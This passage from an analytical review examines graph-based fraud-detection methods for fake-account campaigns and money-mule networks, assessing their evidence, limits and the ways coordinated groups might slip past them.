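Four fifths of the campaigns used fewer than 1,000 accounts each. The largest fifth must therefore have contained more than half of all the accounts.

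The precision figures come from random samples that Facebook's security team inspected by hand. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, but a result of 99.0% requires a sample of at least 96 accounts, and 99.7% requires at least 286. The perfect scores could come from much smaller samples.

For app installs, the team also recorded how attackers had obtained the accounts it reviewed. Malware accounted for 42.9%, fake accounts for 28.6%, social engineering for 21.4% and other methods for 7.1%. These percentages match 6, 4, 3 and 1 out of 14, so the team may have classified as few as 14 accounts, which is too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

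Precision was probably still very high, at least for Likes and follows. But even a 1% error rate among the Page Like accounts would mean about 7,000 innocent users flagged in one month. The figures also apply only to large clusters, under settings that Facebook had tuned to avoid false alarms.

### How many accounts did it miss?

Nobody measured SynchroTrap's recall. Cao and colleagues write that it found "a fairly large portion" of the accounts that Facebook's other methods caught, but they couldn't publish the number. It would have given a rough estimate of recall, though only for the kinds of attack the other methods could find.

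Ikram and colleagues checked their sellers' 4,179 accounts more than a year after buying the Likes and found only 376 (9%) inactive. As with CopyCatch, this figure doesn't measure recall, because Facebook responded to SynchroTrap's large clusters with CAPTCHAs and canceled actions, so a detected account could stay active.

Research on information operations suggests that recall can be low. In their 2026 work on statistical limits, Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 labeled operations, one kind of action at a time, and gave it the number of members to find. Even where detection should have been easy according to their theory, median recall was between 34% and 38%. Part of the shortfall comes from members who never took the kind of action being tested.

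The same experiments show why a tight cluster doesn't prove that one controller runs the accounts. Under one of their four models of chance, the theory predicted that detection would be impossible in 51 cases. A search program still found a group significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but the group contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would in only 15 cases.

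SynchroTrap also does not model how similar two independent users would be. It relies on its thresholds, the cutoff of 200 and human checks to exclude coincidences.

### Does it limit a patient attacker?

Cao and colleagues claim that SynchroTrap limits the total number of actions an attacker can take on any one object, even with unlimited accounts. To avoid detection, the attacker has to spread the accounts' actions over time so that no two accounts match too often.

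The proof divides the detection period into w matching windows and treats an account's schedule as the set of windows in which it acts. If one account's schedule lay inside another's, all of its actions would match the other's, so no schedule may contain another. By Sperner's theorem (1928), the largest possible number of such schedules is the number of ways to choose w/2 (rounded down) of the w windows. With four windows, the cap is six accounts, each active in a different pair of windows.

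The cap grows extremely fast:

| Detection period | Matching window | w | Most accounts per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 day | 7 | 35 |
| One week | 12 hours | 14 | 3,432 |
| One day | 1 hour | 24 | 2.7 million |
| One week | 5 hours | 33 | 1.2 billion |
| One week | 1 hour | 168 | 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

The last row uses the paper's example settings. Its cap has no practical effect because Facebook had about 600 million daily users at the time, and even a five-hour window, the longest in the paper's speed tests, would allow more accounts than that.

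The true limit could be much lower than this upper bound. The two are close only if the program allows almost complete overlap between accounts. The gap depends on the similarity threshold, and Facebook keeps its production settings secret.

As a rough illustration of how much the threshold matters, suppose an attacker divides the week into 165 time slots, 61 minutes apart, so that with a one-hour window only actions in the same slot can match. Each of a million accounts acts on one target in 20 randomly chosen slots. If the threshold is 0.5, two accounts need 14 matches before the program links them. On average, only about eight of the 500 billion pairs would have that many. The target would receive 20 million actions in a week, but no cluster would come close to 200 accounts.

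With a threshold of 0.2, the lowest in the paper's speed tests, seven matches are enough to link two accounts. About one pair in 260 would then be linked, and roughly 400 accounts would form a cluster large enough to report. A low threshold can therefore restrain this attacker, but it also links more innocent users by chance.

The limit is even weaker in practice because Facebook ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. The proof assumes that the attacker can't allow even one matching pair, but with this cutoff an attacker could give 199 accounts exactly the same schedule, as long as they didn't link to any others.

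Cao and colleagues argue that spreading out actions makes attacks less profitable, because attackers need more resources and earn less revenue. Prices reported by Ikram and colleagues suggest that some customers will pay more for gradual delivery. BoostLikes, which delivered its Likes gradually, charged $190 for 1,000 Likes from US users, while the three faster sellers charged between $60 and $95.

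### Why did detections fall?

Cao and colleagues also tracked how many users SynchroTrap caught in each of its first 11 weeks. For Page Likes and Instagram follows, the number dropped after the first month and then leveled off at around 100,000 a week. For logins, app installs and photo uploads, the number varied little.

Cao and colleagues suspect that SynchroTrap caused the drop, either because attackers couldn't replace the accounts they had lost or because they paused to protect the rest. But the first few weeks may have cleared a backlog of old accounts, or attackers may have adapted, as they may have done with CopyCatch. Cao and colleagues took the later, steadier numbers as a sign that the system was still effective, though the number of accounts it missed could have been rising at the same time.

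In each function, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the flagged users twice. Attackers had used these accounts again after they or the accounts' real owners passed Facebook's CAPTCHA or text-message check.

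## Can a group hide behind ordinary-looking activity?

A controller's accounts can also do what ordinary customers do, as the BoostLikes accounts did when they Liked popular Pages. Researchers call this activity *camouflage*.

Camouflage doesn't affect CopyCatch, because an account's other Likes can't undo a core, but it can lower SynchroTrap's similarity. Accounts 2 and 4 in the invented payments table have a similarity of 1. If each had made three more payments that matched nothing, their similarity would be 3/9, or 1/3, although they coordinated exactly as before.

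*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a score that camouflage can't lower, even if the attacker knows the whole graph and how the detector works. The paper considers accounts that add links to either random or popular targets, and hijacked accounts, whose owners' genuine activity serves as the camouflage. A money mule's account would resemble a hijacked one if the mule still used it to pay rent and buy groceries.

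### FRAUDAR's score

FRAUDAR scores a set S of accounts and targets by dividing the suspicion inside the set by its size:

g(S) = f(S) / |S|.

Here |S| is the number of nodes in the set. The total suspicion f(S) is the sum of the weights of the links between members of the set, plus a weight for each node the operator has other reasons to suspect. Links to nodes outside the set add nothing to f(S).

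In the simplest version, every link has a weight of 1 and every node a weight of 0. A complete block of 30 accounts and 10 targets has 300 links and 40 nodes, so it scores 300/40 = 7.5.

Dividing by the number of nodes is a compromise between two worse scores. If the score were the share of possible links that exist, a single account linked to a single target would get the highest possible score, and if it were the total number of links, the whole graph would always score highest.

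Suppose each of the 30 accounts also pays 20 ordinary shops. The 600 new links all lead out of the block, so it still has 300 links and 40 nodes and still scores 7.5.

FRAUDAR also gives less weight to links to popular targets, since many honest customers use the same big shops. A link to a target with d links in total has weight 1/log(d + 5). With natural logarithms, that is 0.28 for a target with 30 links and 0.11 for one with 10,000. The block of 30 accounts then scores 2.11 if nobody else uses its targets.

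The lower weights help keep innocent shops out of the block. With equal weights, adding a supermarket that eight of the 30 accounts use would raise the score to 308/41, or 7.51, so the supermarket would look like part of the scheme. With the lower weights, a supermarket with 10,000 links would raise the score only if at least 20 of the accounts used it.

A link's weight depends on how many links the target has, not how many the account has. Otherwise, accounts could make their links look less suspicious by being more active. The controlled accounts' extra links go to targets outside the block, so they don't change the links inside it or the weights of those links, and camouflage therefore can't lower the block's score.

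The proof doesn't cover honest customers who use the group's own targets. If 10,000 of them used each of the ten targets, the block's score would fall from 2.11 to 0.81. Hooi and colleagues assume that fraudulent targets have trouble attracting that many honest links. This is reasonable when the target is someone who has to buy followers, but less so when stolen money leaves through a large exchange or payment company.

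### Removing the least suspicious node

There are too many possible sets to score each one, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose loss reduces the total suspicion least. When no nodes are left, it returns the highest-scoring set it passed through.

Suppose the graph contains the block of 30 accounts and 10 targets, 100 ordinary customers and 50 ordinary shops. Each customer uses two shops, and each controlled account uses five shops as camouflage, with the links spread evenly over the shops. With equal weights, the removal goes like this:

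| Stage | Nodes | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 190 | 650 | 3.42 |
| After removing the 100 customers | 90 | 450 | 5.00 |
| After removing the 50 shops | 40 | 300 | 7.50 |
| After removing one controlled account | 39 | 290 | 7.44 |

FRAUDAR removes the customers first because they have only two links each. Each shop then has three links left, all camouflage, so FRAUDAR removes the shops next. Any further removal lowers the score, so FRAUDAR returns the block.

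This procedure can miss the best set, but the set it returns scores at least half as much. To see why, suppose the best set has score g. Each member must contribute at least g to the set's total suspicion, or removing that member would raise the score.

When FRAUDAR first removes a member of the best set, all the other members are still there, so the removed node contributes at least g. FRAUDAR always removes the node with the smallest contribution, so every other remaining node contributes at least g too. Adding up the contributions counts each link twice, once for each end, so the total suspicion is at least g/2 per remaining node. FRAUDAR therefore passes through a set with a score of at least g/2.

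The guarantee limits what FRAUDAR can miss. If the set it returns scores 4, no set in the graph scores more than 8. Hooi and colleagues use this to bound how many links an undetected group can have. In a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, a group of 50 accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products could go undetected only if it made fewer than 2% of the possible reviews. This assumes that the group supplies at least half of each product's reviews.

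The limit was looser in the other three graphs, mainly because they contain denser groups of normal users, which FRAUDAR may return instead of the fraudulent group. Hooi and colleagues say that a fraudulent group much less dense than the densest normal groups is unlikely to be detected.

### Testing FRAUDAR

Hooi and colleagues planted blocks of 200 fake users and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews. They tested the blocks without camouflage, and with random camouflage, popular camouflage or hijacked accounts. In all four cases, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on the F measure, which combines precision and recall, as long as the block contained at least 4% of its possible links. The rest of the graph had only 0.06% of its possible links, so the blocks were fairly easy to find.

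They then ran FRAUDAR on a July 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, containing 68% of the possible follows between the two groups.

People checked the result by labeling a random sample of accounts from the block, mixed with accounts from outside it, without knowing which were which. They looked for scam links, bot-like behavior, and deleted or suspended accounts, and didn't use the follow graph.

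| Group | Accounts checked | Apparently fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 125 | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 125 | 40% |
| Outside accounts with similar follower counts | 100 | 25% |
| Random outside accounts | 100 | 12% |

The block is clearly unusual, but the labelers found none of these signs in 43% of the sampled followers. Some of those followers may be innocent, although the labels didn't cover advertisements for follower-selling services, which Hooi and colleagues checked separately. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017) acknowledge in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* that methods seeking the highest average number of links tend to include innocent accounts.

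It's also unclear whether the block had a single controller. Of the sampled followers, 41% had tweeted advertisements for TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services that sold followers, and very few accounts outside the block had. Hooi and colleagues conclude that the block is probably mostly users of these and similar services. Many of them could have been real people running their own accounts.

### CatchSync's two measures

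Jiang, Cui and colleagues took a different approach in *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks*. They built CatchSync, which looks at what kind of targets an account has. Despite its name, it doesn't need timestamps.

CatchSync describes each target by its number of followers and its "authoritativeness", which depends on how important those followers are in the network. Someone who buys followers tends to have many followers but low authoritativeness. The program sorts all targets into the cells of a grid according to these two numbers, then calculates two measures for each account:

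- *Synchronicity* is the chance that two random picks from the account's targets fall in the same cell.
- *Normality* is the chance that a random pick from the account's targets falls in the same cell as a random pick from all the nodes in the graph.

If all 20 of an account's targets are in the same cell, its synchronicity is 1. If that cell holds one in a thousand of all nodes, the account's normality is 0.001. An ordinary user follows a mix of celebrities and friends, so their synchronicity is much lower. For each level of normality there is a minimum possible synchronicity, and CatchSync flags accounts that exceed it by a margin more than three standard deviations above the average.

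Camouflage weakens this signal. If the account replaces half of its 20 targets with ordinary ones, each in a different cell, its synchronicity falls from 1 to (10² + 10)/20², or 0.275.

In artificial graphs with about three million nodes, CatchSync's accuracy was 0.956 without camouflage. When half of the planted accounts' links were camouflage, accuracy fell to 0.764 if those links went to random targets and 0.792 if they went to popular ones. The best competing method fell to 0.525 and 0.433, respectively. These figures are useful mainly for comparing the methods, because only about 1% of the nodes were planted accounts and accuracy means little when bad accounts are rare.

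The results on real data are harder to interpret. Jiang, Cui and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.751 for CatchSync on 1,000 Twitter accounts, of which volunteers judged 173 suspicious. But half of the 1,000 came from accounts that CatchSync had flagged, so at least 327 of those 500 were false positives by the volunteers' judgment. That would limit accuracy to 0.673 and precision to 35%. The reported accuracy may come from a different threshold.

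Jiang, Cui and colleagues argue that many of the apparent false alarms were really group attacks, which people can't recognize by looking at one profile at a time. That is plausible, but it makes the labels a poor test. Combining CatchSync with a detector that analyzes tweet content raised the reported accuracy to 0.813. The 36% improvement in the paper's abstract is the combination's gain over the tweet-content detector alone.

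### Small groups and spectral methods

*Spectral* methods treat the graph as a large table of ones and zeros and summarize it with broad patterns, often fewer than 100. A large group of controlled accounts may appear as one of these patterns. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) proved in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* that a small enough group does not appear in the summary.

Their program, fBox, uses this absence as a clue. It calculates how many of each account's links the summary reproduces. The summary mainly captures popular interests, so it reproduces an ordinary user's links better than those of an account in a small, isolated group. fBox then compares accounts that have the same number of links and flags those with the fewest reproduced.

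fBox flagged about 150,000 Twitter accounts as the worst 1%, and manual checks of small samples found a precision of at least 93%. None of these accounts were among the 8,211 flagged by SpokEn, a spectral method. In tests with planted groups, fBox still caught more than 80% of the controlled accounts when half of their links were camouflage.

Shah and colleagues say recall is "effectively impossible to calculate" because nobody knows how many fraudulent accounts there are. fBox flags a fixed share of accounts whether or not the network contains any fraud, so its precision would be lower on a cleaner network.

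### Starting from known accounts

A detector can also look for small groups near accounts that investigators have already caught. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes Leas, a program Google used to do this with YouTube comments. Many of the fake comments were just "nice" or "lol", so their text was little help in identifying them.

Leas builds a graph linking users who commented on the same videos within a 30-day period. Starting from a known spam account, it searches the nearby graph for a cluster that is well connected to that account but poorly connected to everyone else. In August 2015, it used 955 known accounts to find about 24,000 others.

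Leas reached 8,500 accounts from more than one starting point. Reviewers sampled 36 of these and confirmed that all were fake. They also confirmed 98 of 100 accounts sampled from the other 15,500, but that sample came only from very dense clusters, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in looser clusters, where mistakes are more likely. Google was using Leas regularly when the paper came out. Its main limitation is that somebody must first catch a member of the group.

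### Linking accounts by shared addresses

All of these methods rely on which targets the accounts choose. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) instead groups accounts accessed from the same IP addresses, regardless of what the accounts do. This can find accounts that post nothing malicious, such as those that criminals use to collect personal information or send commands to infected computers.

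EvilCohort first discards accounts accessed from only a few IP addresses. It links the remaining accounts according to how many addresses they share and uses a standard algorithm to divide them into tightly linked groups. Stringhini and colleagues tested EvilCohort on one day of email from 21 million accounts at a large webmail provider, including about 170,000 that the provider's spam filter had already detected.

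| Minimum number of addresses | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts found | Flagged accounts in groups judged innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 56% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0.7% | 0% |

(The paper prints 58% for the first row, but its own counts give 56%.)

Stringhini and colleagues chose a threshold of 10, which kept errors low but missed nine in ten known spam accounts. EvilCohort flagged 1.2 million accounts at the provider over five months.

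The error rates in the table are probably too low, because Stringhini and colleagues judged whole groups, as Facebook's investigators did for CopyCatch. They counted a group as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. A looser check, which counted any account that had sent at least one email marked as spam, confirmed a majority of the flagged accounts.

Shared IP addresses still identify malicious accounts much better when accounts are examined in groups than one at a time. Flagging every account accessed from ten or more addresses would have been wrong 32% of the time, because many people log in from several places. The groups that EvilCohort wrongly flagged were small, with nine accounts on average, compared with at least 370 for the malicious groups. Internet providers may have caused these false matches by reassigning addresses among their customers. A bank looking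 for a few dozen mule accounts would be less able to filter by group size.

Ordinary-looking activity doesn't affect these links, since buying groceries from an account doesn't change which machine logged in. But a controller can avoid creating them by using a separate connection for each account. EvilCohort also ignores accounts accessed from only one address, so it would miss someone who ran fifty accounts from one computer at home. SynchroTrap's login comparison could catch that person if the logins were close together in time, but Facebook's cutoff of 200 accounts would exclude a group of fifty.

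### Faster searches

FRAUDAR removes nodes one at a time, which is too slow for a large payment company that wants to stop fraud as it happens. *Dupin* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), developed with Grab, a Southeast Asian delivery and payments company, removes many nodes at once on parallel processors. It supports FRAUDAR's score and four others, including one that weights each link by the amount of money.

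Grab faces coupon abuse, in which a group of customers and merchants repeatedly trade with each other to collect discounts. These groups are small and dense, while the customers of a popular shop form a large, sparse group.

According to Jiang, Yao and colleagues, existing parallel methods took more than 1,000 seconds on graphs of this kind, and their fraud prevention fell to 45% on graphs with billions of links. In experiments, Dupin raised that figure to 94.5%. It improves on earlier methods mainly by searching faster and more accurately for the same kinds of dense groups, so it has the same difficulty with fraud that doesn't form dense groups.

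### Where the camouflage guarantee stops

FRAUDAR's guarantee covers groups that add ordinary-looking activity, but it offers little protection against small groups. With equal weights, a complete block of *a* accounts and *b* targets scores *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is always less than *a*. Fifty accounts therefore always score below 50, however many targets they share. The Twitter block scored about 1,400 by this measure, so a group of 50 could not have been the densest block in that graph.

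The guarantee also doesn't help when each account has its own targets. If each of 30 accounts has ten targets that no other account shares, there are still 300 links, but they connect 330 nodes. The score falls from 7.5 to 0.91, even though the controller runs the same number of accounts and makes the same number of payments.

Between these extremes, a controller with a large pool of accounts can use different ones for each target. Ban, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *FraudTrap*, argue that this defeats FRAUDAR and similar methods because the block becomes too sparse. They compare targets instead of accounts, and treat two targets as similar if a large share of the accounts that use either one use both. In an example with a planted group, the accounts had made fewer than 7% of the possible links, yet every pair of fraudulent targets in the sample had accounts in common. Camouflage barely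 affected the comparison. But the method depends on targets sharing accounts, so it can't help when every account has its own targets.

Ignoring time has drawbacks too. FRAUDAR gives a dense block the same score whether the group acts in a minute or over a year, so waiting doesn't hide it. But FRAUDAR also can't use the timing clue that exposes accounts 2, 4 and 6 in the payments table. Their block with payees W, X and Z scores 9/6, or 1.5, while the whole table scores 19/10, or 1.9, so FRAUDAR would return all six accounts and all four payees.

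The camouflage experiments also used fixed patterns that the researchers chose in advance. A real controller can change its accounts' behavior after a detector catches some of them, but the planted accounts never changed theirs. FRAUDAR's proof holds against any camouflage, but the accuracy figures for CatchSync and fBox might be lower against an opponent who adapts.

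## How do graph methods trace money through groups of mule accounts?

A Like goes directly from an account to a Page, but stolen money enters one account, passes through one or more others, and then has to leave for somewhere the bank can't freeze it. A detector can therefore look for accounts that carry money between the same places, even if they don't all share the same payees.

Suppose twelve mules each receive money from one of four accounts and send it to one of two others. Each mule has only one payee, so CopyCatch would find nothing if it required two shared targets. But all the money flows from the same four accounts to the same two. *FlowScope* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program that searches for flows like this.

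### FlowScope's score

FlowScope sorts accounts into three roles. *Sources* are accounts at other banks that mostly send money into the bank, *destinations* are accounts at other banks that mostly receive money from it, and *middle accounts* belong to the bank's own customers. The program searches for a small set of accounts in which a lot of money passes through the middle accounts and little stays there. Li and colleagues reason that launderers have a limited number of accounts and that the bank may freeze any money left in them.

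For each middle account, let *f* be the smaller of two amounts, the money it received from the set's sources and the money it sent to the set's destinations. Let *q* be the larger. At most *f* can have passed through the account, and *q* − *f* is the mismatch. The score of a set S is

g(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ [*f* − λ(*q* − *f*)],

where the sum covers the middle accounts, |S| counts the accounts in all three roles, and λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. Li and colleagues use λ = 4.

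Suppose three mules stand between one source and one destination. Each receives 100 and sends 95, so each contributes 95 − 4 × 5 = 75, and the score is 225/5 = 45. The score falls quickly if they keep more:

| Each mule receives | Each mule sends | Contribution per mule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 95 | 75 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A group whose mules keep a fifth of the money therefore scores zero. Cash withdrawals and payments to anyone outside the set also count as money kept. An account that sends the destinations more than it received from the sources gets the same penalty.

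The mules don't all need the same destination. If they used two destinations instead of one, the score would be 225/6, or 37.5. If each mule had its own source and destination, the score would be 225/9, or 25, the same as for one mule alone.

The score is an amount of money, so large flows score higher than small ones. A company that receives 10,000 from one customer and pays 9,900 to one supplier scores about 3,167, far more than the three mules do.

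### Removing accounts one at a time

Like FRAUDAR, FlowScope searches greedily, repeatedly removing the account with the lowest priority. A middle account's priority is *f* − λ*q*/(1 + λ), which is its contribution to the score divided by 1 + λ. A source or destination's priority is the total amount it sends or receives within the set. The search ends when one of the roles has no accounts left.

Suppose the example also includes an ordinary customer who receives 100 from the same source and sends 20 to the same destination. The customer contributes 20 − 4 × 80 = −300, so the six accounts together score −12.5. The customer's priority is −60 and each mule's is 15, so FlowScope removes the customer first and the score rises to 45. Removing a mule next would lower the score to 37.5, so FlowScope returns the source, the three mules and the destination.

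Launderers may also send money through several layers of mules, so FlowScope copies the bank's list of accounts once for each layer. Nobody knows the number of layers in advance, so the program tries each number up to a limit and keeps the best result.

Tariq and Hassani argue in *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) that this fixed structure can't capture more complex flows. Their program links each transaction to later ones within a time window and then looks for closely connected groups of transactions.

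### How much money can escape?

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much money a group can launder without being detected. For flows with one middle layer, the average amount per account is at most

(R × ĝ + λε) / (1 − λη).

- ĝ is the score of the set that FlowScope returned.
- R is the ratio of all accounts to middle accounts just before the search first removes a member of the best set.
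- ε is roughly the largest amount that any member exchanges with accounts outside the group.
- η is the group's total mismatch divided by the money that passes through.

Suppose ĝ is 45 and R is 2. A group with no mismatch and no outside transfers can launder at most 90 per account. If η is 0.1, the limit rises to 150, and if η is 0.2, it rises to 450. There is no limit when η is 0.25, as in the last row of the table, where each mule keeps 20 and passes on 80.

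Outside transfers also weaken the limit. If ε is 100, the first limit rises from 90 to 490. Li and colleagues assume that ε is small because camouflage costs launderers money. This is reasonable for accounts that criminals opened themselves, but a recruited mule may already receive a salary and pay rent through the account, and those transfers cost the launderer nothing.

These transfers don't change the group's score, but they can make the search discard a mule too early. Suppose one of the three mules also receives a salary of 60 and saves it. While the employer is still in the graph, the mule's priority is 95 − 0.8 × 160 = −33 instead of 15.

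The limit applies per account, so a controller can launder more in total by using more accounts. The limit also depends on ĝ, which may come from a legitimate flow. If a bank's business customers pass along huge sums, small mule groups can easily go undetected.

### Testing FlowScope

Li and colleagues planted artificial groups of accounts in two datasets. One contained a week of transfers among 6.1 million accounts from an unnamed bank in August 2017. The other covered about 11,000 accounts from a Czech bank between 1993 and 1998. The planted middle accounts forwarded the money they received, which is the pattern FlowScope searches for. Each camouflage transfer was between 100 and 1,000, while a planted group in the larger dataset moved at least 300 million.

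The table shows the average F measure over a range of laundered amounts, for groups of seven sources, five middle accounts and three destinations.

| Method | Bank, 2017 | Czech data |
|---|---|---|
| FlowScope | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| SpokEn | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| FRAUDAR | 0.53 | 0.59 |

FlowScope's lead was much smaller in the 2017 data when the groups had five sources, nine middle accounts and one destination. It scored 0.63 and SpokEn scored 0.61.

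FlowScope reached an F measure of 0.9 on the groups in the first table only when they moved about 76 million per account in the 2017 data, or 1.1 billion for a group of 15. (The 76 million isn't labeled as a per-account figure in the paper, but no other reading fits the charts.) In the Czech data, 240,000 per account was enough. FlowScope would probably miss a mule ring that moved a few thousand per account through a bank like the one in the 2017 data.

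The first bank had also labeled one real laundering group, with four sources, twelve middle accounts and two destinations. One middle account received about 452 million yuan and sent almost all of it on. Li and colleagues scaled the group's transfers down and then gradually raised them to their real size. FlowScope reached the same accuracy as the other methods when the group was moving roughly 10% less money, and it was the only method to identify exactly the right accounts.

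This is one success in one attempt, so it is very weak evidence about recall. A method that catches only one such group in twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing the test. The test also can't measure precision, since nobody checked what else FlowScope would have flagged at the bank. The bank already knew about this group, so the groups it hadn't found may look different.

### Adding time

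FlowScope adds up all the transfers in its data regardless of when they happened, so an account that pays out 95 on Monday and receives 100 on Friday looks the same as one that forwards the money within ten minutes. *CubeFlow* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) divides the data into time bins and compares the money going in and out of each middle account within each bin. It uses 20-minute bins for bank data like FlowScope's and three-day bins for the Czech data.

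In each time bin, a middle account contributes *f* − 0.8*q*. This is one fifth of its contribution in FlowScope with λ = 4, so the main change is the addition of time bins. When CubeFlow divides by the size of the set, it counts time bins as well as accounts, which favors flows concentrated in a few short periods.

Suppose a mule receives 100 at 10:05 and sends 95 at 10:15. Both transfers fall between 10:00 and 10:20, so the mule contributes 95 − 80 = 15. If the mule waits until 10:25, the transfers fall into different bins, which contribute −80 and −76. A controller can therefore avoid detection by waiting a little longer. CubeFlow can also miss money that a mule forwards within a minute, if the two transfers fall on either side of a bin boundary.

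Sun and colleagues planted groups in which all of a middle account's transfers fell into the same bin. CubeFlow's average F measure on the Czech data was 0.94 to 0.97, against 0.64 to 0.73 for the best competing method. But they didn't test FlowScope, so it is unclear how much the timing helped. Their one real group also had four sources, twelve middle accounts and two destinations. It is apparently the same group that FlowScope found, so it isn't a second independent success.

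*Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)*, by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), presents a program called Conan. It requires only that money arrive in an account before it leaves, rather than using fixed bins. An operator gives Conan a list of suspected sources and destinations, and it looks for the subset with the most money flowing through it per source and destination.

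Conan doesn't count the accounts in between, so spreading the money over more mules doesn't lower its score. If 30 mules carried the same total as the three in the example, FlowScope's score would fall from 45 to 7, but Conan's would stay at 285/2, or 142.5.

The payments company Grab has deployed Conan. In a test on Grab's data, an earlier detector supplied a list of suspects in credit card fraud, of whom 64.9% were truly fraudulent. Conan narrowed the list and raised precision to 95.8%. When Jiang and colleagues ignored the order of payments, precision reached only 82.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 82.4% as the result *with* the order of payments, so the benefit of using it is uncertain.)

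The paper doesn't report how many of the fraudulent suspects Conan dropped. Conan also depends on the first detector to find the ends of the flow, although it can find new accounts in the middle. In a test on trades in digital collectibles, it found 15 fraudsters that the first detector had missed.

### Looking only at the shape

*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) ignores both transfer amounts and times. *Smurfing* means splitting a large sum into smaller transfers through several people's accounts. In its simplest form, one account pays several mules, who all pay the same receiver and don't pay each other.

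GARG-AML gives each account a score between −1 and 1, based on the links among the account, its counterparties and their counterparties. The score is the share of links required by the mule pattern that are present, minus the share of links ruled out by the pattern that are present. An account that pays three mules who all pay one receiver fits the pattern exactly and scores 1. If one mule doesn't pay the receiver, the score drops to 2/3. If two of the mules also pay each other, it drops further, to 1/3.

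Deprez and colleagues tested only on synthetic data. They planted smurfing groups in 66 random networks and also used two datasets from an IBM simulator, with 0.5 million and 2.1 million accounts. Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen launderer scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent account, so guessing would give 50%. In the IBM rows, an account counts as a launderer if more than 10% of its transactions are laundering.

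| Data | GARG-AML | FlowScope |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks, separate groups | 88% | 58% |
| Random networks, new accounts as mules | 76% | 46% |
| Random networks, existing accounts as mules | 41% | 60% |
| IBM, smaller dataset | 61% | 50% |
| IBM, larger dataset | 55% | 50% |

The third row is the most relevant to recruited mules, whose accounts already have links to other people. GARG-AML did worse than guessing in that row. In the smaller IBM dataset, only 16 of the 1,000 accounts GARG-AML scored highest were launderers, compared with four or five in a random selection. Training a classifier on the scores raised the 16 to as many as 175.

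GARG-AML did better on IBM accounts that were used almost entirely for laundering, with 82% in the smaller dataset and 91% in the larger. But the larger dataset had at most about ten such accounts.

FlowScope's 50% score partly reflects the test setup. Deprez and colleagues limited it to three groups with at most ten accounts in each role, or 90 accounts. The smaller dataset has about 2,300 launderers, so FlowScope could have reached only about 52% even if all 90 were launderers. However, its precision was zero, so it seems to have picked innocent flows.

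The results in the table come from a version of GARG-AML that ignores which way the money went. A version that uses the direction did worse on the same two IBM tests. One reason is that it gives the mules a score near zero, even in a perfect smurfing pattern. It mainly picks out the accounts at either end, and most accounts in a smurfing group are in the middle.

### Who controls the flow?

If several accounts receive money from the same few sources and quickly send nearly all of it to the same few destinations, they are probably coordinated, unless they have a common business reason. But the flow doesn't show who coordinates them. The three mules in the example score 45 whether three people follow a recruiter's instructions or one person has all three passwords. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as shared devices or logins.

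A shared flow can also serve more than one criminal group, because one laundering agent can work for several networks (Tariq and Hassani, 2026). The method in their paper, *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, therefore lets an account belong to more than one group.

Connections within a network are also easy to overinterpret. *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs* (Climaco, 2026) searched part of the Ethereum blockchain for addresses that repeatedly received at least $5,000 and forwarded at least 99% of it within about three and a half hours. (This search would miss the three mules in the example because they keep 5%.) It found 283 such addresses, which together with their counterparties formed a network of 1,690 addresses. Of these, 98.3% were connected to each other, and six of the connected addresses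 were under US sanctions.

Climaco considers this consistent with a coordinated operation. But he built the dataset by starting from one of the sanctioned addresses and following transfers outward, so most of the addresses were likely to be connected anyway. The network also includes 66 very busy addresses or known services, a category that covers exchange wallets. Two strangers who use the same exchange would be connected through it.

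Flow methods also miss controllers who don't pass money along a common route. For example, FlowScope wouldn't detect fifty accounts run by one person if each account just received a salary and paid ordinary bills.

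## How well do banks' mule models work, and do they find the controller?

FlowScope detects a pattern of flow that its designers specified in advance. A bank with records of past investigations can use supervised learning instead. Ahmad and Deodhar tested this approach on data released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of India's central bank. The data contain about 400 million transactions dated July 2020 to July 2025, of which roughly 238 million belong to accounts labeled as mule or not mule.

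### Turning bank tables into a graph

A bank keeps its records in tables that refer to one another. Each row in the transaction table points to an account and a counterparty, and each account points to a customer and a branch. Ahmad and Deodhar turned every row into a node and every reference into a link. Their graph has seven kinds of node: accounts, transactions, customers, counterparties, branches, addresses and postal codes.

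The counterparty, address and postal code nodes hold no information of their own and only connect other nodes. Linking accounts through these shared nodes keeps the graph small. If 1,000 accounts share a postal code, the graph needs 1,000 links to that code instead of the 499,500 needed to link every pair of accounts directly.

The model describes each node with a list of 128 numbers. It updates every list in three rounds, each time using the lists of the nodes linked to that node. By the end, an account's list reflects its own transactions, the counterparties in them and other customers' transactions with those counterparties. It also reflects the accounts that share its address or postal code, and what those accounts did. The model then converts the list into a probability that the account is a mule.

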